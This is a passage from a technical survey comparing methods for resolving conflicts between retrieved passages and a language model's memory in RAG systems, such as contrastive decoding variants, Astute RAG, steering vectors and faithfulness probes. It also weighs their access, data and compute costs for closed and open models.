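Suppose a user asks who the British monarch is, and the system retrieves a page from 2019 that names Elizabeth II. The model learned in training that Charles III became king in 2022. If we reuse the invented probabilities from the Irish question, Elizabeth II has a probability of 0.40 with the passage and 0.02 without it, and Charles III has 0.55 with the passage and 0.90 without it.

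A model following a strict prompt answers Elizabeth II. CAD at a strength of 0.5 also gives that answer, just as it gave 1971 on the Irish question. Ordinary decoding would have given the right answer here, Charles III. A conflict probe that works correctly flags the sentence about Elizabeth II, but the answer still depends on how the system uses the flag. ProbeRAG trains the model to attend to flagged text, which favors Elizabeth II, while Zeng and colleagues' filter removes it, which leaves Charles III.

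If the page is instead from 2023 and the model's training ended before September 2022, the two names swap, but the probabilities can stay the same.

| Method | Old page, current memory | Current page, old memory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | Elizabeth II (wrong) | Charles III (right) |
| CAD | Elizabeth II (wrong) | Charles III (right) |
| Probe, more attention to flagged text | Elizabeth II (wrong) | Charles III (right) |
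| Probe, flagged text removed | Charles III (right) | Elizabeth II (wrong) |

Each method is right in only one of the two situations. The page's date would show which situation applies, but none of these methods uses it.

### Detecting a conflict and choosing a side

A system has to decide whether passage and memory conflict and, if they do, which to trust. Pham Van and Tran write the second decision as an application of Bayes' rule. Among conflicts,

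odds that the passage is right = prior odds × P(evidence if the passage is right) / P(evidence if memory is right)

The prior odds that the passage is right rather than the model's memory depend on where the system is used. In Wang, Wan and colleagues' web searches, they were 52.6 to 47.4, or about 1.1. For a well-kept company handbook, they might be 19. Suppose the model gives the same answer from memory every time, and this is four times as likely when memory is right as when the passage is right. Dividing the prior odds by four gives 0.28 for the web, which favors memory, and 4.75 for the handbook, which favors the passage.

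A conflict signal doesn't show whether the passage or the model is right. AdaCAD measures conflict by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the passage, which stays the same if the two are swapped. On GRACE's wrong facts, AdaCAD's contrast strength averaged 0.375 when Llama knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't. The passage is wrong in both groups, so this is a less direct test than comparing conflicts where the passage is right with conflicts where it is wrong.

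Internal conflict signals have the same limitation. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses attention maps to predict conflicts and adjusts contrastive decoding to their severity. But a severe conflict can occur because either the passage or the model's memory is badly wrong.

### Using confidence to choose

One external approach is to favor whichever source makes the model more certain. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, score each token as

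score(t) = z_without(t) + α × [z_with(t) − z_without(t)]

α = H_without / (H_without + H_with)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model is uncertain. If the passage makes the model more certain, α rises above 0.5, and if it makes the model less certain, α falls below 0.5. Because α stays between 0 and 1, adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) mixes the two distributions, while CAD pushes beyond the one with the passage.

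Kim and colleagues gave each model the top passage from a retriever. These are Llama-3-8B's exact-match scores, averaged over three question sets. Gold passages are the ones that support the answer, and noisy passages are the rest:

| Decoding | Gold passages | Noisy passages | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no passage | – | – | 40.9 |
| Ordinary, with passage | 77.7 | 19.7 | 44.8 |
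| CAD | 69.2 | 14.8 | 38.2 |
| ACD | 78.6 | 25.4 | 48.4 |

ACD helps most with noisy passages and does no harm with gold ones. But many noisy passages are probably irrelevant rather than false, and irrelevant text is more likely than false text to leave a model uncertain. On NQ-Swap, where the passage states a false answer, ACD scored about as well as ordinary decoding with the passage. Kim and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also means ACD offers little protection against a clear false statement. They tested only base models and warn that chat models may begin their answers differently when given a passage, which would distort ACD's comparison of predictions with and without the passage.

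Jiang and colleagues propose Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which compares the probability of the top token with and without the passage. Each token's weight is

weight(t) = p_without(t)^(1 − τ) × p_with(t)^τ

If the top probability is higher with the passage than without it, τ is 1 plus the divergence, which is AdaCAD's rule. Otherwise τ is 1 minus the divergence, which moves the answer back toward the model's memory.

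To test ARR, they first asked each model every question in three phrasings without a passage. They counted its memory as right if it answered all three correctly and as wrong if it missed all three. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Decoding | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
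| CAD | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| ARR | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

When the prompt contained a false passage, models using ordinary decoding almost never gave the correct answer they had learned in training. When the passage gave Lyon as the capital of France, all four models repeated the error. ARR does much better, but it still fails on more than three quarters of the false passages. It can also lower scores when the passage is correct. On Natural Questions with gold passages, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4 to 48.4.

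The test may also overstate how well ARR works. A model that misses all three phrasings may never have learned the answer, so its confidence will be low just when its memory is wrong. But the model may have read an outdated fact thousands of times and be confident in it. In the monarch example, the model is more confident without the passage, both when the passage is outdated and when its memory is. ACD sets α to 0.31 and ARR sets τ to 0.81, and both choose the remembered answer each time, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

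### Passages that disagree with each other

Retrieved passages can also contradict one another, and the model's memory may not help if the question is about a company's private data. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called DRQA, built from 568 invented company facts. One question is how much a grocery chain reduced food waste in a certain quarter. Only one of the retrieved documents has the current answer. The others may give a false figure in slightly tentative wording, give an older figure with only the document's date to show its age, or not answer the question.

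Their decoding method, DCCD, works as follows:

1. For each document, the model answers yes or no to whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is the document's confidence score.
2. At each token, DCCD also measures how certain the model is when it reads that document alone. The sum of the two scores is s.
3. DCCD takes the logits with all documents in the prompt and adds a contrast between the documents with the highest and lowest s:

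score(t) = z_all(t) + (s_best − s_worst) × [z_best(t) − z_worst(t)]

With five documents per question, DCCD raised DRQA accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 15.0% to 20.3% for Phi-3-medium. Even with DCCD, Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the three, got almost four in five DRQA questions wrong. DCCD's gains on four standard question sets ranged from 0 to 1.7 points.

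DCCD's yes-or-no question contributes much more than its token-level score. Removing the question lowered Qwen3.5-2B's result on DRQA by 6.3 points, while removing the token-level score changed it by only 0.2. But an outdated document also contains an answer, so the model can reasonably reply "yes" to it too. Much of DCCD's gain may therefore come from setting aside documents that don't answer the user's question. To find the current figure, the model has to compare dates across documents, which it can't do when asked about one document at a time.

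Astute RAG compares sources using only prompts. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable knowledge. Each passage carries a label showing whether it came from memory or retrieval. The model then groups the passages that agree, separates conflicting groups and drops irrelevant passages. Finally, it writes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable one, considering the passages' sources, how many agree and how thorough they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the model's own confidence as a further criterion.

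In one example, Claude was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. From memory, it wrongly answered Zachary Levi. One retrieved document seemed to support this, but four others named Jason Lee. Claude gave 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi.

Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on four question sets from 55.5% with ordinary RAG to 61.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 53.7% to 59.2%. When Claude's answers from memory and from ordinary RAG conflicted and one of them was right, Claude with Astute RAG picked the right one about 80% of the time. When every passage was unhelpful, Claude scored more than 50 points lower with ordinary RAG than with no passages, while Astute RAG brought it close to its no-passage score. These results are from 2024 models, and Wang, Wan and colleagues caution that less capable models may benefit less. Counting agreement among passages can also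 mislead, since ten pages that copied the same old article would form a large and convincing group.

GRACE reports less favorable results for Astute RAG. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the method avoided most of the losses when the retrieved facts were wrong, but it scored only 40 when they were right, compared with 64 to 72 for methods that follow the context.

### Setting the prior

Pham Van and Tran argue that any fixed rule has this kind of weakness. If a share π of the contexts is right, a rule's expected score is

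π × score on right contexts + (1 − π) × score on wrong contexts

Suppose one method scores 70 on right contexts and −60 on wrong ones, while a more cautious method scores 40 and −10. If 90% of the contexts are right, the first method averages 57 and the cautious one 35. If half are right, the first averages 5 and the cautious one 15.

The paper's system therefore lets the user set π. It asks the model six times for facts relevant to the question, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each fact is, partly from how often it recurs. The model then gives one answer from the context and one from memory. A selector adjusts the probabilities of the two answers to π and declines to answer if neither exceeds one half. When given the true π, the system never scored significantly below the best rival on GRACE, and it scored up to 26 points higher. It had no advantage on questions where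 the model lacked the knowledge. A user would have to estimate π, for example by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand.

### Steering away from the first passage

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* looks inside the model for the cause of bad choices. Its dataset contains 5,781 cases in which passages disagree. Three of the six conflict types have one right answer: misinformation, temporal conflicts (facts that change over time), and inferential conflicts (conclusions that require reasoning across passages). The other three call for a summary that covers every passage fairly.

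Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states separated conflicting from consistent sets of passages, with AUROCs above 0.85 for most types of conflict. The researchers conclude that the model is aware of the conflicts. But they made the consistent sets by removing the passages that disagreed, so the probes may have partly detected the length of the prompt.

The model also relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. When a name referred to several people, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the influence on Llama's summary, even though there were about three passages on average. The researchers also ran each passage alone, averaged the resulting hidden states, and compared that average with the state produced by all the passages together. At every layer, the combined state was biased toward the first passage's state.

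Shuffling the passages didn't remove the bias. The new first passage still had 59.0% of the influence, as expected if the model is biased toward the first position. Answering the question under several passage orders and combining the results would be a stronger external remedy.

The internal remedy is a steering vector that points from the combined state toward the average of the single-passage states. The researchers computed it from 20% of the data, without using the right answers, and added it at every token when testing on the other 80%. The results below are percentages for questions with one right answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the response that the passages support.

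| Model | Conflict | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | inferential | 24.8 | 37.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | misinformation | 27.5 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | temporal | 19.5 | 38.7 | 53.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | inferential | 35.7 | 45.7 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | misinformation | 51.8 | 56.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
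| GPT-OSS-20B | temporal | 63.2 | 64.1 | 84.5 | 83.2 |

Accuracy rose and faithfulness fell in all six rows. The researchers attribute the fall to reasoning that combines several passages and so goes beyond their wording. The model may also have added more unsupported claims, and the scores don't separate the two causes. On summaries, by contrast, steering made Llama use the passages more evenly and raised faithfulness by 10 to 13 points.

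Correcting the position bias probably explains only part of the accuracy gain. A different vector, which simply makes the model rely more on its context, produced about three quarters of the gain on Llama.

Giving passages equal weight makes sense when summarizing different views, but it doesn't identify the true passage in a factual dispute. In one of the misinformation cases, the question is whether activating a certain enzyme reduces lung fibrosis in mice. Only the first of the three passages is true, so shifting weight away from it would make the right answer less likely.

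## Access, data and computing cost

Anyone can add a strict instruction to a prompt, but steering a model away from its first passage requires a copy of its weights. Methods also differ in the data they use, the computing time they add to each answer, and the work they require for each new model. The token figures in this table come from Lee and colleagues, and the detection times come from Rathmayr and colleagues. The details of CANOE's hardware and ProbeRAG's training data come from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*. An A100 is an Nvidia processor for data centers.

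| Method | Access | Data | Training | Extra computation per answer | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | text | none | none | 3% more tokens | retest the wording |
| CAD | next-token scores | tuning questions | none | 18% more tokens | recheck the strength |
| Instructive Decoding | next-token scores | tuning questions | none | 101% more tokens | recheck the strength |
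| Accept-or-Repair | next-token scores | tuning questions | none | 71% more tokens | recheck both strengths |
| CANOE | weights | 10,000 generated examples | all weights, on four A100s | only the reasoning it writes | train again |
| ContextFocus | hidden states | about 1,700 questions with passages | none | one vector addition per token | new vector, layer and strength |
| ProbeRAG | weights, hidden states, attention | 13,500 examples, plus 1,000 for the probe | probe and a small set of added weights | splitting the text, probing ten statements | new probe, train again |
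| LettuceDetect-large | text | RAGTruth's labels | a separate encoder | 81 ms | recheck the threshold |
| Grounding Probe | text, and an open observer | 15,090 labelled answers | 14–50 minutes | 60–198 ms | recheck the threshold |

### Computation per answer

Lee and colleagues count every token that a model processes, including prompts, and divide by the count for plain sampling. CAD runs the model twice but processes only 1.18 times as many tokens as plain sampling, because its second prompt leaves out the passage. Instructive Decoding includes the passage in both prompts and processes 2.01 times as many.

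CAD's ratio applies to answers of a few words and rises with answer length. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, 900 of them from the passage. For a 10-token answer, CAD adds 110 tokens to the original 1,010, or 11%. For a 500-token answer, it adds 600 tokens to the original 1,500, or 40%.

The compute needed for Accept-or-Repair depends on how often the first answer fails the support test. An accepted answer takes the same compute as plain sampling. A rejected one can also require an answer without the passage, a CAD repair and an Instructive Decoding repair, which brings the total to about 4.4 times that of plain sampling. Lee and colleagues found that 82 to 86% of first answers pass the test on ordinary passages, so the average there should be at most about 1.6 times that of plain sampling. But the runs happen one after another, so a few users will wait much longer than average.

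Detectors vary even more in how much computation they need. Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of it. Semantic entropy, for example, compares several sampled answers and takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one, according to work that Rathmayr and colleagues cite. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe needs one pass through the observer model, which takes 60 ms with a 3-billion-parameter model and 198 ms with a 14-billion-parameter one. The classifier adds less than 0.5 ms. Running the probe and LettuceDetect in parallel on separate A100s took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone.

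ProbeRAG probably adds the most delay. GPT-4o rewrites the retrieved text as single facts, repeating the subject's name in each, so it may write more tokens than the passage contains. The answering model then processes the ten selected statements for the probe before it starts answering. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method noticeably increases computation.

A developer could avoid most of this delay by splitting each document into statements and probing them when the document enters the database, since neither step depends on the user's question. The developer would then have to probe every stored statement, including many that are never retrieved, and probe them all again for a new model.

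### Data and training

ProbeRAG keeps training cheap with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A:

new W = W + B × A

Gao and colleagues used a rank of 16, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

CANOE trained every weight in the same comparison. Training with the Adam optimizer usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB, so using four was reasonable. But CANOE's reward would also work with LoRA, so this difference comes from how the researchers ran the methods rather than from external training itself.

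For detectors, labels can cost more than computing. RAGTruth's labels are free, but a company that wants labels for its own documents has to pay annotators. At five minutes per answer, labelling 15,090 answers would take about 1,260 hours, while fitting the probe takes less than an hour. Labelling 500 answers to test an existing detector would take about 42 hours.

### What closed models allow

A provider can withdraw access quickly. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log probabilities or a custom sampling temperature. OpenAI had already restricted both in earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message refusing log probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got log probabilities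 from GPT-5.1 by setting its reasoning effort to "none", but lost them when also requesting output in a fixed structure. GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer that setting.

Without next-token scores, a customer can't run CAD or its variants, Accept-or-Repair in its standard form, or detectors based on the generator's own probabilities. An API (the interface through which programs use a hosted model) may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In that case, 1971 may be missing from the list when the passage is left out, and CAD can't calculate its ratio. CAD would also require the customer to send two requests for every token. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that supported settings differ by model, so a developer has to check each model's settings.

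Fine-tuning is closing too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives these dates for its self-serve service:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
- From July 2, organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new ones.
- From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to create one.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Support for custom rewards will end sooner. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a 2026 forum thread, writes that reward-based training is available only for o4-mini, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned version. If the user is right, customers can't rely on OpenAI's service for training like CANOE's.

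Steering and ProbeRAG have never been possible through OpenAI's API, because it doesn't return hidden states or let users change them. Other providers set their own rules, but any method that changes a model's internal activity needs either the model's weights or a service that allows such changes.

### The cost of switching to an open model

A customer who wants to use internal methods can switch to an open model, but may lose some quality, depending on which models are involved. In Vectara's 2025 FaithJudge results, Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as GPT-4o, but its hallucination rate was almost 10 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That gap may have changed since. The customer should measure the difference between models with a faithfulness test, because a model that knows more isn't necessarily more faithful.

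Users who switch from a closed model to a small open one to apply internal methods may also face a wider gap in faithfulness than the one between the best open and closed models. Most tests of internal methods used small models, and the largest open models need far more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB of memory and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB. If the closed model is 15 points more faithful than the small model, and steering raises the small model's score by 10 points, switching makes the answers 5 points less faithful.

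### What an observer can replace

For detection, a company can avoid much of the access problem by running a small open model as an observer alongside a closed one and probing the observer's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter observer had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers. This is lower than its score for all six generators together, but still useful for ranking answers by risk.

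An observer model can't steer the closed model, because the closed model generates each token from its own hidden states. Changing the observer's hidden states affects only the observer's own output. The company can reject a flagged answer or request a revision, but these steps affect the closed model through its prompt, not its hidden states.

An observer also can't reliably detect knowledge conflicts, because its memory differs from the generator's. Suppose a price changed after the observer's training ended but before the generator's did. A passage giving the current price would contradict the observer's memory but agree with the generator's, so a conflict probe on the observer would falsely report a conflict. Checking whether the answer agrees with the passage avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on either model's memory.

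### When the model changes

Providers can retire closed models on their own schedule. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after its release. Customers who rely on prompts will have to retest them on the replacement. OpenAI is also closing its evaluation platform on November 30, 2026, so customers need to keep their test questions and scoring code elsewhere.

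An observer also helps because it can stay the same when the generator changes. Rathmayr and colleagues left each generator in turn out of the probe's training data, then tested the probe on that generator's answers. They estimate that leaving a generator out lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. However, all six generators date from 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes. The threshold also needs checking if the new generator's error rate differs.

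Replacing the observer takes more work. The user has to extract new hidden states and refit the probe, which takes less than an hour on an A100. If the model is of an unfamiliar kind, the user also has to search for the best layer. Even running the same observer at a different numeric precision can worsen the probe's performance. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this by accident, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

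Open weights don't expire, so their users can choose when to upgrade. But each upgrade requires a new steering vector or another round of fine-tuning. Methods such as KPI and RAGLens also need a sparse autoencoder for the new model, which someone may have to train first. Some open systems also depend on closed models. ProbeRAG, for example, depends on GPT-4o, and OpenAI scheduled one version of that model for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

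### A firm using a closed model

A firm that answers 10,000 customer questions a day with GPT-6 Astra and has never fine-tuned a model can't use contrastive decoding, reward training or steering. It can use only prompts and separate checkers. The strict prompt is the cheapest option to try first, and the firm can compare it with opinion prompts and demonstrations on a few hundred of its own questions.

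For short answers, the firm can also use a version of Accept-or-Repair that replaces rejected answers with new samples from the strict prompt. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this version used 1.56 times as much computing as plain sampling. Its combined score for edited and ordinary passages was 71.9, compared with 74.9 for the full procedure and 70.5 for the best baseline. Some of this version's score depends on blocking the remembered option in multiple-choice questions, which this API may not allow. The firm could delete the option from the question instead, but it would need to test the effect.

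For longer answers, a cheap second model can check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. At the September 2026 prices in OpenAI's changelog for GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens), 10,000 checks that each read 2,200 tokens and write 20 would cost $2.30, plus any reasoning tokens. Writing the 10,000 answers with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $60 if each had a 2,000-token prompt and 200 tokens of output, so the checks would add less than 4% to the bill.

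A probe on a 3-billion-parameter observer would take only about 10 minutes of A100 time for the same 10,000 answers, but the firm would have to maintain a server and another model. The probe is worth adding only if it catches errors in the firm's own answers that the text checker misses.

### A hospital running an open model

A hospital that runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own machines can use every method in the table without sending patient records off-site. It can apply CAD or Accept-or-Repair immediately, since it has the next-token scores. Steering adds almost no time per answer, but the staff would have to check that the chosen steering strength doesn't harm answers from ordinary passages.

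The standard version of ProbeRAG sends retrieved passages to GPT-4o to be split, so the hospital would need to use a local model for that step. When Gao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead, exact match fell by an average of 2.3 points over three models and five tests. The largest drop was 5.3 points, and scores rose slightly in three of the 15 comparisons. The hospital can therefore keep the whole system in-house with a modest loss in exact match, though it would still need one or more processors for the LoRA training.

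To detect unfaithful answers, the hospital can use the hidden states of the model that generates them, so it doesn't need a second model. Rathmayr and colleagues have published a probe for Llama 3.1 8B that takes about 120 ms per answer on an A100. They fitted it at 16 bits per weight and haven't tested it on compressed models. Hospitals with limited hardware often compress a model to 4 bits per weight, so the hospital should refit the probe at the precision it uses.

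The probe's input is limited to 4,096 tokens and the answer comes last, so a long patient record would push some or all of the answer out of the input. Staff would have to give the probe only the passages the answer relies on, or refit and test it with a higher limit. RAGTruth contains no clinical notes, so doctors or nurses would need to label a sample of answers before anyone relies on the scores. This labeling would probably cost the hospital more than the computing.
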